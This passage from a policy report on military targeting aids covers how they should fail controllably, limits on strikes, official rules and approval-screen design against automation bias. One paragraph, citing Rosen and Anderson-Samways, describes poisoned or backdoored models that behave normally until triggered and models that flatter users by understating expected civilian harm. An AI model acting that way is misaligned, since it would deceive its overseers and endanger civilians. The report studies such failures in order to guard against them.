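The practical answer to Perrow is to limit the harm from any failure, whatever its cause. Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do before a person corrects it, which depends on the danger of the task and how long correction takes. Suppose a staff approves four strikes an hour on an aid's advice and compares the results with independent evidence every twelve hours. An unforeseen fault could lead to 48 wrong strikes before they notice. If they had to pause after every fourth strike until someone had made the comparison, it could lead to only four. Scharre thinks human control limited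 the harm from Patriot in this way, because people halted the batteries after each loss, which prevented a long series of them.

A limit of this kind can also fail. The standby order was one, and a false missile track led an officer to lift it. The evidence for lifting a limit should therefore come from outside the system being limited. Waiting for that evidence can be dangerous, however. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. Some might have if every launch had needed a second opinion. A staff choosing buildings to strike usually has time to wait. A cap on strikes also does not help with omission errors, because a launcher that the aid failed to mark can still fire until somebody finds it without the aid.

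## Writing the requirement to fail controllably

No single safeguard covers every failure on the list, so a buyer has to specify several. The requirement to fail controllably has five parts. Operators must know beforehand how the aid fails, notice when it is failing, and be able to stop the effects in time. If they don't stop them, the harm must stay limited. Operators must also have a fallback, a rehearsed way of doing the task without the aid.

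No official standard appears to use the phrase "fail controllably". The version in this report draws on government rules for military AI and older ideas from safety engineering. A contract with only the line "the system shall fail controllably" would be of little use, because the supplier and buyer could interpret it differently and no tester could prove either wrong.

### Five parts and a clause for each

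The clauses below continue the example of the aid that marks rocket launchers in drone video. The figures are invented, and another aid would need different ones.

| Part | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Know | Before first use and after every update, each operator sees 20 recorded cases, ten of which the aid got wrong, and picks the ten she thinks it got wrong. At least eight picks must be right |
| Notice | If the video stops or the newest image is over ten minutes old, the screen shows this within five seconds. At normal workload, operators also catch nine in ten of the wrong marks that testers plant without any warning |
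| Stop | When operators notice a wrong mark, they cancel any action based on it before it becomes irreversible, in at least 95 of 100 trials at the busiest rate the unit expects |
| Limit | No more than four strikes may rest on the aid's marks before someone compares the results with evidence from outside the aid. Neither the software nor the shift can lift this limit |
| Carry on | Within 15 minutes of losing the aid, the section is searching the most important part of its sector by hand, without data that came from the aid |

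An operator who picked ten cases at random would get eight or more right only about once in 87 attempts. Passing the "know" clause is therefore fair evidence that an operator has learned how the aid fails, and much stronger evidence than a signed briefing sheet.

The rates for noticing and stopping errors multiply. If operators catch 90 per cent of wrong marks and cancel 95 per cent of those in time, they stop about 86 in every 100. Both clauses sound strict, but a buyer who relied on them alone would still accept about one uncorrected error in seven, so the requirement also includes a limit to deal with those errors.

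Turning off the aid does not withdraw the outputs it has already sent. Suppose a faulty map update makes the aid misplace launchers from six in the morning, and a supervisor turns it off at nine. By then it has sent out 40 positions. Some are in the target list, others are on the maps of two neighbouring units, and one is in a fire order. The supplier therefore has to build a recall function, which lists everybody who received an output since a chosen time and marks those outputs as withdrawn on their screens. Recall matters most with an aid that drafts and sends orders automatically.

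Limits slow a unit down, and its commander should know by how much before agreeing to one. If a staff approves four strikes an hour and must stop after every fourth for a half-hour comparison with outside evidence, four strikes take 90 minutes instead of 60, and the rate of strikes falls by a third. A commander who discovers this in the middle of a battle will probably lift the limit. Working it out in advance might give the commander time to find another analyst to make the comparisons while the staff carries on.

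The fallback will nearly always cover less than the aid did. If the aid screens 1,000 vehicles an hour and two analysts can each examine 120 by hand, the section can cover 240, or about a quarter. The unit has to decide beforehand which quarter to cover and, when the fallback begins, tell troops in the rest of the area that nobody is looking for launchers near them.

Most of the clauses apply only when the aid has produced something. When it misses a launcher, there is no mark to question and no order to cancel. Operators can discover such misses only by searching some of the video without the aid, and they will discover them slowly. If the aid misses two launchers in every 1,000 vehicles and the section searches 5 per cent of the video unaided, the section will find, on average, one miss per 10,000 vehicles, while the aid makes 20. The useful clause for omission errors is therefore the limit.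 Where a missed launcher could hit a camp, the aid must not be the only means of searching for it.

A supplier can build the stale-data warning and the recall function, but it cannot sensibly guarantee how many wrong marks a tired analyst will catch or how many analysts the commander will put on a shift. The buyer should therefore put the requirements for the software in the contract and the requirements for the unit in the conditions for bringing the aid into service. If everything goes into the contract, the supplier will bargain the clauses about analysts and staffing down to a promise of "operator oversight", and nobody will be responsible for the staffing.

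### No safe place to stop

Railway engineers build signals so that a fault turns them red. Trains then stop, which keeps them out of most kinds of danger. This design is fail-safe, meaning that a fault puts the system in a harmless state, usually by stopping it.

A decision aid has no equivalent of the red signal. If it stops, the operator sees an empty map and may well conclude that nothing is there. The map is also empty when the aid has searched the whole sector and found nothing, so a designer has to make the two cases look different.

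Stopping is closest to safe when the aid only proposes attacks, since without a proposal there is usually no strike, but it is dangerous when the aid also protects people. If an aid like Maven lost its no-strike data while everything else kept working, officers would be choosing targets without seeing the hospital next door, even though an engineer might record only the loss of one function among many. The requirement for such an aid should state that losing the no-strike data also suspends target recommendations.

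Stopping can also lose a battle, for example if an air-defence crew's decision aid shuts down during a missile attack. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper on bringing civilian research into defence, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) observe that classical safety engineering has a system halt when it meets conditions outside those its engineers validated. They argue that in defence and crisis management it is often better to continue in a degraded state, because "inaction can itself be a mission failure".

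| Concept | What the system does after a fault | Trouble with a decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Goes to a harmless state, usually by stopping | Stopping may remove a warning or hide a threat |
| Fail-operational | Keeps its full function, usually by switching to a spare | A second copy of the same model makes the same mistake |
| Graceful degradation | Continues with reduced function, and says so | The system has to detect the fault first |
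| Fail controllably | Any of the above, or carries on wrongly while people notice, stop it and recover | People need time, and evidence from elsewhere |

A buyer can combine these. The launcher aid might switch to a spare server if its computer fails, continue on one camera if it loses the other, and stop marking after dark. The requirement to fail controllably adds the case in which the aid is failing but does none of this because it detects no fault.

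Sofia and colleagues also want systems to adjust how much risk they accept while running. Decision aids need a restriction on this, because if the software lowers its alert threshold in a busy hour, its error rate changes and the error figures beside the analyst's screen become wrong without her knowing. A clause can allow only a named person to change the threshold and require the screen to show the current setting.

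### The time budget

Sofia and colleagues write that operators must be able to intervene, override or abort at "operationally relevant timescales". They give no figures, and they could hardly do so for every weapon and task, but a unit can work out its own. The time it takes to detect the error, check it and cancel the action must be less than the time that remains before harm:

detection + checking + cancelling < time available

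The available time ends at the last moment when cancelling still works. For a gun crew this is just before they fire, and for a missile that accepts an abort command it is shortly before impact.

Suppose the aid sends a position to a firing unit that will shoot 120 seconds later. A watch officer takes 30 seconds to notice that the position lies in a village. An analyst takes 60 seconds to compare the position with a fresh image from another drone. The crew receives and confirms the cancellation 20 seconds later. These steps take 110 seconds, which leaves 10 seconds before the unit would have fired.

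Now suppose three doubtful positions arrive together and the same analyst checks them in turn. Checking all three takes 180 seconds, so the last cancellation gets through after 230 seconds, nearly two minutes too late. The second is also late, at 170 seconds. The same software, analyst and procedure that met the requirement for one case fail it for three. In a steady stream, this analyst can keep up only if doubtful cases come at least a minute apart. The stop clause therefore has to specify a rate of work, and a supplier who demonstrates the aid with one case at a time has not shown that it meets the clause.

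A crew can meet the deadline on average and still miss it often. If the total averages 110 seconds and typically varies by about 15 seconds either way (a standard deviation of 15, on a bell curve), the crew will miss the deadline in about one case in four. To meet it 95 times in 100, they would have to bring the average down to about 95 seconds.

The unit could add analysts, wait longer before shooting, or reverse the default so that the crew fires only after a second confirmation. A case still waiting in the queue would then cause a delay instead of a strike. For a list of buildings, this is nearly always better, provided the person confirming looks at something other than the aid's screen.

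In air defence, a delay may let a missile through. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, less than the 110 seconds in this example. When no arrangement fits the time available, the buyer should record that the stop clause fails for that task, rather than leave the clause in the contract and assume that a crew will be quicker in war than it was on the range. The accepting authority can then decide openly whether tighter criteria and limits on where the system may fire are enough protection.

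### Failures that come with a warning, and failures that don't

Software can detect some of its own failures, so a buyer can demand a warning for each of these. A program can tell that a video feed has stopped when new frames no longer arrive, and that a record is old by comparing its date with today's. With more difficulty, it can measure how far an image differs from those in its training data and warn that the scene is unfamiliar.

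*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary aid for a submarine crew watching ships through a periscope. When a fishing boat with a harpoon comes into view, the aid's scores for "military" and "civilian" are too close to support a clear decision, so the screen shows a warning that the crew should help classify the boat. A coloured overlay then shows that the harpoon raised the "military" score, and the crew can see why this is a mistake.

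This is a good example of a controlled failure, but it depends on luck. If the software had given the harpoon slightly more weight, the "military" score would have been high enough to stand, and no warning would have appeared. The software would have made the same mistake for the same reason, but with greater confidence. It cannot report this kind of error because nothing in its own measurements indicates one.

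Suppose an aid rates 1,000 buildings and gets 50 wrong. It attaches a warning to 80 ratings, and 30 of those are wrong. The warnings are useful, since more than a third of the flagged ratings are errors. But 20 errors remain among the 920 ratings without a warning. A reviewer who checks only flagged buildings will miss all 20, and one who still checks every building may look at the unflagged ones less carefully than she did before the warnings existed.

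Some silent failures may be deliberate. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, lists several that researchers have observed in experiments with advanced AI models. An enemy who corrupts the training data can teach a model subtly wrong behaviour. A tampered-with model may behave normally in every test and change only when it meets a particular trigger. A model may also tell its users what they want to hear, for instance by understating expected civilian harm when a higher figure would hold up the mission. Nobody should expect an aid to warn of any of these failures. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the aid to keep a readable record of its reasoning. This would help an investigator afterwards, but it is a weak check at the time because the record comes from the same model as the recommendation.

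Protection against silent failures therefore has to come from outside the aid. It can be an independent check, or a limit that holds whether or not anyone suspects a fault. When a Pentagon advisory panel discussed ways of turning AI off in 2019, one member suggested using ordinary software with predictable if-then rules, or a hardware cut-out that makes certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* reports his remarks and gives the example of the gear in old fighter aircraft that kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way.

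A similar rule for a decision aid might block any recommended target within 500 metres of a listed hospital until a second officer has examined it, or hold all recommendations if their number doubles within an hour. The rule's writers need not foresee why the aid will go wrong, but they need a current hospital list from a source other than the aid's own data.

### What the official texts require

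Governments have endorsed several of the five parts in general terms. The same panel, the Defense Innovation Board, proposed that American military AI should be "governable". Breaking Defense reported that the board's draft covered the ability to "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption" and to disengage or deactivate systems that behaved in unintended ways. On the day it presented the text, the board changed the last part to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", because one member felt strongly that the word "human" should appear. Another member, Michael McQuade, said the principle was that the military needs a way to detect when a system is doing something unintended. An off switch alone would not satisfy that, since people need a reason to press it. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted a shorter version, which keeps the ability to detect unintended consequences and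 to deactivate a system but doesn't specify who or what should deactivate it.

The governability principle in NATO's 2021 AI strategy has the same two elements and adds appropriate interaction between people and machines. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and other states have joined it. The declaration treats detection and deactivation as examples of safeguards against failure. It also covers training, so that people who use military AI or approve its use understand its limits and resist automation bias. It expressly includes decision aids but is not legally binding.

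The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the American rule with the most engineering detail. Its guidelines are meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. The original 2012 version already included a rule that a weapon unable to complete an engagement as the operator intended should either seek further input from the operator or end the engagement (Firlej and Taeihagh, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020).

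JSP 936, Britain's 2024 policy on dependable AI, applies across the Ministry of Defence, not just to weapons. It works mainly by making named senior officers responsible and requiring teams to assess risks and gather evidence throughout a system's life.

| Text | Applies to decision aids | What it contributes | What a drafter must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "governable" principle | Yes | Detecting unintended consequences, deactivation | Time limits, recall of earlier outputs, a fallback |
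| NATO governability | Yes | The same, plus suitable interaction with people | The same |
| Political Declaration | Yes, by name | Safeguards against failure, training in the aid's limits | Figures, and some means of enforcement |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition | Only as part of a weapon system | Asking the operator or ending the engagement | Rules for aids that stand alone |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Named responsibility, risk assessment, evidence | Figures for the particular aid and unit |

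None of these texts sets a time limit. That is reasonable for documents that have to cover payroll software as well as targeting, but a supplier can truthfully claim to follow all of them even if nobody could stop its aid within 120 seconds.

### Decision aids and the rules for weapons

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision aids, which analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They attribute the omission to a mistaken belief that decision aids preserve human judgement because they only shape the decision to use force.

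They are right about stand-alone aids, but the boundary is less clear than they suggest. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking them. The directive could therefore cover a ranking program in a missile battery but not the same program on a laptop at headquarters, even though both might contribute equally to a wrong strike.

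Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposals would extend the directive to aids. They want one identifiable person to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and they want operators to review every such target carefully at each stage of the targeting process. If a unit received 100 recommendations a day and each review took five minutes, reviewing them all at six stages would take 50 hours of work a day, or just over six eight-hour shifts. A unit without enough people for this would have to accept fewer recommendations, which may be what they intend.

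*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, goes further and proposes treating the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring many aids under rules for testing and review, but it would also apply language written for weapons to software that has no engagement to end. The meaning of "terminate" is obvious for a weapon, but for an aid someone would have to specify whether it means blanking the screen, recalling earlier outputs or halting the strikes based on them.

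The American rules were under revision throughout 2026. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego sent the defence secretary a letter asking, among other things, how the new version would guard against harm from the recommendations of decision aids. The update had not been issued by late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing over what its definitions should cover. Anyone who cites the directive in a contract should name the edition, because the meaning of a clause that refers to "3000.09 as amended" could change every year.

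Congress took up the same question in its bills for the 2027 defence authorisation act. Lawfare noted that the 2026 act had already increased congressional oversight of autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee text that comes closer to the five-part requirement than any of the policies above. Systems would have to allow human supervision and intervention or termination, provide adequate monitoring data, keep records of how they selected targets, and include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses, which would be a better source for failure lists than self-driving cars.

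Manual control is a useful fallback only if people can still do the work by hand. The committee seems to have noticed this, since another section of its bill would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects essential military skills.

The House committee's bill was less detailed but dealt with decision aids more directly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change", which supports the view that the directive's 2023 edition does not cover those uses. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December, so a buyer can borrow its ideas but cannot yet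 cite it as an obligation.

International rules are further off. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options for governments: add decision aids to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no special approach. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to produce a text, and it is still undecided whether it will be binding. Even strong rules on weapons that select their own targets might not cover software whose output a person approves.

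### The charge of safety theatre

Some critics think requirements of this kind do harm. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that military AI is far less reliable than its marketing suggests, and that accuracy measured on a model is weak evidence of how the system performs in combat. She uses the phrase "safety theatre". Applied to decision aids, her criticism would be that an off switch and a human approver are easy to add and look reassuring in a briefing, but don't make the aid more reliable. A buyer might accept a worse aid because somebody can press stop, and if a strike went wrong, the person who hadn't stopped it would be blamed.

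The American delegation to the UN talks conceded part of this when it said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgement, if any (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh). The delegation was arguing against a strict rule of human control, but its remark counts equally against a mostly nominal approval step.

A unit that treats control as a substitute for reliability also risks more wrong strikes when its reviewers tire. Suppose an aid proposes 100 strikes, 20 of them mistaken, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the mistakes. Two wrong strikes go ahead, the same number as with an aid that makes only two mistakes in 100 and whose reviewers catch neither. But if the first aid's reviewers tire and catch only half the mistakes, ten wrong strikes go ahead. An aid should therefore have to meet a minimum standard of accuracy in the conditions where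 the unit will use it, as well as fail controllably.

The reply to Khlaaf is that the requirement has no value until a unit has met it in a trial at operational speed, with its own people, a realistic queue and unannounced mistakes. An off switch that operators press too late would fail that trial, even if it looked good in the briefing. This answers the criticism in principle, but it works in practice only if someone has the means to run the trial and the authority to reject the aid.

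Both points are open to doubt. The Senate committee would have the Pentagon's operational testing office ensure that the systems its bill covers work against an adaptive enemy, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Tsotniashvili, an expert whom Oyer and O’Shaughnessy (2026) interviewed for *Small Wars Journal*, called the bill a step forward but warned that without ways of holding people to account it might preserve only the appearance of human control. If the office can test only a few aids, nobody will know whether operators of the rest can stop a wrong strike in time, even if the contracts for those aids contain all five clauses.

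## Designing the display and the approval steps

An operator can stop a wrong recommendation only if she notices that it is wrong, and the display can make that easier or harder. Its designers choose when she sees the aid's recommendation, what number appears beside it and how many clicks it takes to reject it. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from studies of doctors and paid online volunteers. It can suggest designs worth trying with a targeting staff, but it can't show how well they will work there.

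### Judging before or after seeing the advice

People who see a machine's answer first tend to start from it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from 82 to 46 per cent when an AI suggested the wrong category. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave an AI's estimate about half the weight in their final answers, and more when they were short of time.

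A designer can hide the advice until the operator has recorded her own judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of this and two other ways of making people think first. Their 199 online volunteers looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, while others had to either decide first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the suggestion.

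When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64 per cent of the time if they saw it straight away, and 48 per cent of the time if they were made to think first. Thinking first also raised the share of correct answers from 8 to 27 per cent, still far below the 49 per cent that people managed without AI. The three methods of making people think first worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having them decide first over a simple delay.

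Overall accuracy hardly changed (57 per cent against 56), because people who had to think first also rejected more good advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, making people think first reduced correct answers from about 72 to 67 per cent. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the aid is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. But a targeting staff should treat following bad advice as worse than missing good advice. If it counts the first error as ten times as harmful, making people think first is worthwhile once the aid is wrong about 3 per cent of the time.

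People who have already made a judgement can be hard to persuade. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People adopted the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when it rightly contradicted their first judgement, and kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it.

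Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and that a second person settles any disagreement. In their data, this method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than a person advised by AI. When the AI was wrong, however, the method did 11.9 points worse, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It also needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

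The tie-break amounts to a majority vote of three, which is a poor rule for approving strikes. Suppose two analysts and an aid would each mistake 5 per cent of civilian buildings for military ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would wrongly approve about seven in every 1,000 civilian buildings. If the staff approved a strike only when the aid and the first analyst both judged the building to be military, and held every other case, they would wrongly approve only two or three. They would also hold about one real target in ten, if the aid and the analyst each recognise 95 per cent of real targets.

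Judging first is also hard to arrange when an approver works through a list of the aid's nominations. She already knows the aid's answer for every building, because the list includes only those it rated as military. To avoid this, the unit would have to mix in buildings that the aid rated as civilian, and if those made up a fifth of the list, she would have a quarter more cases to review. If she cannot check the aid's score by eye, she can still answer a narrower question first, such as whether the building in this morning's image looks like a school.

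*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding an AI's output from accountants until they have recorded their own estimate. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or just entrench a mistaken first estimate.

### What "80%" ought to mean

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the share of recommendations that turn out to be right. Of 100 recommendations marked 80%, about 80 should be right. Chance alone could easily produce a count from 72 to 88, but a count of 60 would show that the 80% figure is too high.

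Suppose an approver accepts everything marked above 75%, and her display is overconfident.

| Confidence shown | Recommendations | Right if calibrated | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 78 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 52 |

She approves the 200 recommendations in the top two rows and expects 30 of them to be wrong, but 62 are. If the display had shown the true rates, only the top row would have passed her rule, and she would have approved 22 wrong recommendations. She approved the other 40 while following her rule exactly, so reminding her to be careful would not have prevented those errors.

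Alerts are less often right where launchers are rare, so a display that is calibrated in one sector can badly overstate the probability that an alert is right in another. If an alert is right 80% of the time where 200 of every 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the same alert would be right only about 25% of the time in a second sector where 20 are. Testers therefore need to check calibration separately for each kind of sector. They also need to check more than calibration, because an aid that marked every vehicle in the second sector as "2% likely" to be a launcher would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help operators find launchers.

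Some percentages on a screen are model scores, not probabilities of being right. In the submarine example from *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, the software gives a fishing boat 28 per cent for "training ship" and 20 per cent for "patrol boat". Those scores show that the model did not clearly match the boat to one class of vessel. Nobody can take 28 per cent to mean that the model is right 28 times in 100 until a tester has compared many such scores with known answers.

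Even an accurate confidence figure may not change what people do. In one version of the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues added a line with the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low, and found no significant difference from showing an explanation alone.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that expose errors

An explanation can make people more willing to accept a recommendation without helping them notice when it is wrong, and Romeo and Conti conclude that this is common. An explanation improves people's judgment if it leads them to accept more of the correct recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones. *Black Box Warfare* did not establish whether its extra detail had this effect.

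Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software, illustrate the difficulty. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested them with 92 radiologists. Romeo and Conti report that the heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. However, the groups did not differ significantly overall.

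Vasconcelos and colleagues had better results with 731 people solving mazes. They argue that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes the answer much easier to check. Anyone can trace a line drawn through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall, even if finding the route would have taken several minutes.

The submarine's heatmap may work in the same way, because the officer can see that the coloured object is a harpoon. The software also draws a second heatmap for the civilian label, which highlights the boat's rigging, so he can see what supports each answer. By contrast, if an aid gives a man a score of 87 and explains that he often changes phones, the approver can't tell from this whether he is a militant. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, doubts that anyone could retrace such a classification in the time available,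 and expects reviewers to ask whether the result looks right. A more useful explanation would link each reason to a record that the approver can open, such as the evidence that the phone was his.

Designers can also show past cases instead of a verdict. Cabitza and colleagues showed 16 orthopaedists similar X-rays from earlier cases. Romeo and Conti describe this approach as prompting reflection without replacing the doctor's judgement. A targeting screen could show buildings from past cases that looked military, as long as it included those that turned out to be civilian.

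### Dates, sources and the evidence against

An approver can't catch an outdated record if the screen hides its date. She most needs the date of the oldest record the recommendation depends on. If the display gives only the newest date, a drone image from this morning can make the evidence look current even when the entry that calls the building a barracks is years old. She also needs to know how many separate origins the evidence has. Secrecy may prevent her from seeing who supplied a report, but the display can still show the report's date and whether it shares an origin with another.

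Adding all of this to the screen at once could make matters worse. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, warn that too much information can tire people until they leave the decision and their sense of responsibility to the machine. In a hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues, however, people checked less when a dashboard merged everything into a single score, although their decisions were no worse. A reasonable compromise is to show one line with the oldest date and the number of separate origins, and to keep the records themselves a click away.

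The screen should also have a field for evidence against the recommendation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people don't check easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the machine's recommendation anyway. Putting that evidence beside the recommendation helps with the weak form. For the strong form, a unit could require a second officer's approval whenever that field contains any evidence.

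An analyst or a separate database should fill the field, because the model that made the recommendation would probably miss the same things again. An empty box could mean either "searched at 09:40, nothing found" or "nobody has looked", so the display must show which is true.

### Making refusal as easy as approval

Many systems ask people to give a reason for approving something, which is meant to make them think. Romeo and Conti find little support for relying on accountability alone. Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked a system's recommendations more thoroughly when told it might err, while stressing their responsibility made no significant difference. After dozens of approvals in a shift, operators who must give a reason may well just enter "confirmed" each time.

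A stronger step is to require a second source that the aid did not use and that could reveal the likely error. Wolf's example of an additional feature for the reviewer to apply is the reported check that a person nominated by Lavender was male. If ten of 100 people nominated are civilians, and two of those ten are women, the check removes the two women and leaves eight civilians. It adds a fact that the aid's rating didn't settle, but it's a weak test of whether a man is a militant.

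Rejecting an AI's recommendation often takes more work than approving it, and that extra work alone can lead people to approve errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct any figure they flagged as wrong were more likely to accept wrong figures. Paying participants for accuracy had no consistent effect.

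A targeting screen might let an officer approve a recommendation with one click but require a one-minute form to refuse it. Refusing 20 bad recommendations would then take 20 minutes, which a staff behind on its quota will be reluctant to spend. Developers need to know why officers refuse, or they can't correct the aid. But the refusal can take effect immediately, and the officer can tap one of a few listed reasons or explain at the end of the shift.

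### What the law requires the approver to know

Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but Wolf considers the rule likely to be part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty.

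On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military cost, such as lost time or missed targets. He considers a precaution that would halve the false positives of two different aids. If 20 of every 100 people or objects an aid proposes as targets are civilian, the precaution spares ten of them. If only one in 100 is civilian, it spares one for every 200 proposals. The same delay might therefore be legally required with the first aid but not the second. A force that doesn't know its aid's error rate can't tell which precautions the law requires, so Wolf's first step is to establish that rate.

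He also argues that the duty covers every stage at which a civilian could become a target by mistake, including the choice of a threshold score. In his example, a person who shows every feature the aid looks for has a 99 per cent probability of being a real target, but only half of all real targets show every feature. Lowering the threshold finds more real targets but puts more civilians at risk. Whoever sets it is making a decision that falls under Article 57, perhaps without seeing a single case. The approver should at least be able to see the threshold and who set it.

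*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines the reported Israeli systems and warns that bias, system errors and speed can distort human oversight. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) covers the separate rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander has to judge whether the harm would be excessive, but armed forces also use numerical cut-offs for expected civilian deaths. If the display turns an estimate green because it is below the cut-off, an officer can easily mistake the colour for a judgement that the attack is proportionate. The display should show the estimate as a range, without a colour, beside the assumptions about who will be in the targeted building at the time of the attack.

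The arguments in these articles imply a minimum for the display, though none of them specifies a screen layout. The approver must be able to see which facts would make the object a lawful target, the records that support them, some evidence the aid did not use, and the aid's error rate in similar conditions. She also needs to confirm that the coordinates match the building and to see which civilians may be there. Article 57 requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so she needs a control that can still halt the attack after she has approved it.

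### One approval screen, before and after

A hypothetical screen lists 40 buildings in order of score. The first entry reads "Building 17, military, 91%" beside a small picture and a large green button marked "Approve". The option to reject is in a menu and opens a form. The screen shows no dates. The officer spends about ten seconds on each building.

On the redesigned screen, she opens Building 17 and sees this morning's image without a rating. She taps "military", "civilian" or "can't tell". The screen then shows the aid's rating, with a count of how often similar ratings have been right in this kind of district. Below that, it shows the age of the oldest essential record (14 months) and an analyst's note that playground equipment was visible on Tuesday. A yellow band marks the aid as untested in dense urban areas. "Approve", "Reject" and "Hold" are the same size, and "Approve" stays inactive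 until she has opened a source the aid did not use.

The times below are invented, and a unit would have to measure its own.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Extra seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Officer judges before seeing the rating | Following wrong advice because it came first | 20 |
| Age of the oldest essential record | Stale data | 3 |
| Contrary-evidence field | Evidence against the target that nobody consulted | 12 |
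| Out-of-envelope warning | Use in untested conditions | 2 |
| Source the aid did not use | Errors that aid and officer share | 30 |
| Equal buttons, including "Hold" | Approving because refusal takes longer, or because no one offered a way to wait | None, but a held case needs work later |

Chiou and Lee support such warnings, arguing that a system should communicate its limits when they matter instead of in a terms-of-use document. The software can trigger the warning from the map, the date and the type of camera, without detecting its own mistakes. If the band appears on every case, the unit should reconsider whether to use the aid there.

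The submarine display similarly shows the harm that could result from wrongly choosing either label, and it logs the officer's click on the warning. The camp-protection display in the same white paper lets an officer postpone a decision to gather more information. Both displays are manufacturers' concepts, so they are useful as sketches but not as evidence that officers would make fewer mistakes.

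### Spending the seconds where they matter

These changes give up much of the speed that a force buys such an aid for. At ten seconds each, 100 recommendations take 17 minutes. With another 67 seconds each, they take more than two hours, and a mobile launcher may have gone by then. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much friction can overload people and lower their performance. Participants in the meal experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, and officers who dislike a screen will look for ways around it.

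The best response is to scale the checks to the stakes and the uncertainty. Suppose 20 of the 100 recommendations go through the full sequence, at 77 seconds each. The other 80 keep the dates, contrary evidence and warnings but skip the initial judgement and the second source, at 27 seconds each. The batch then takes about an hour.

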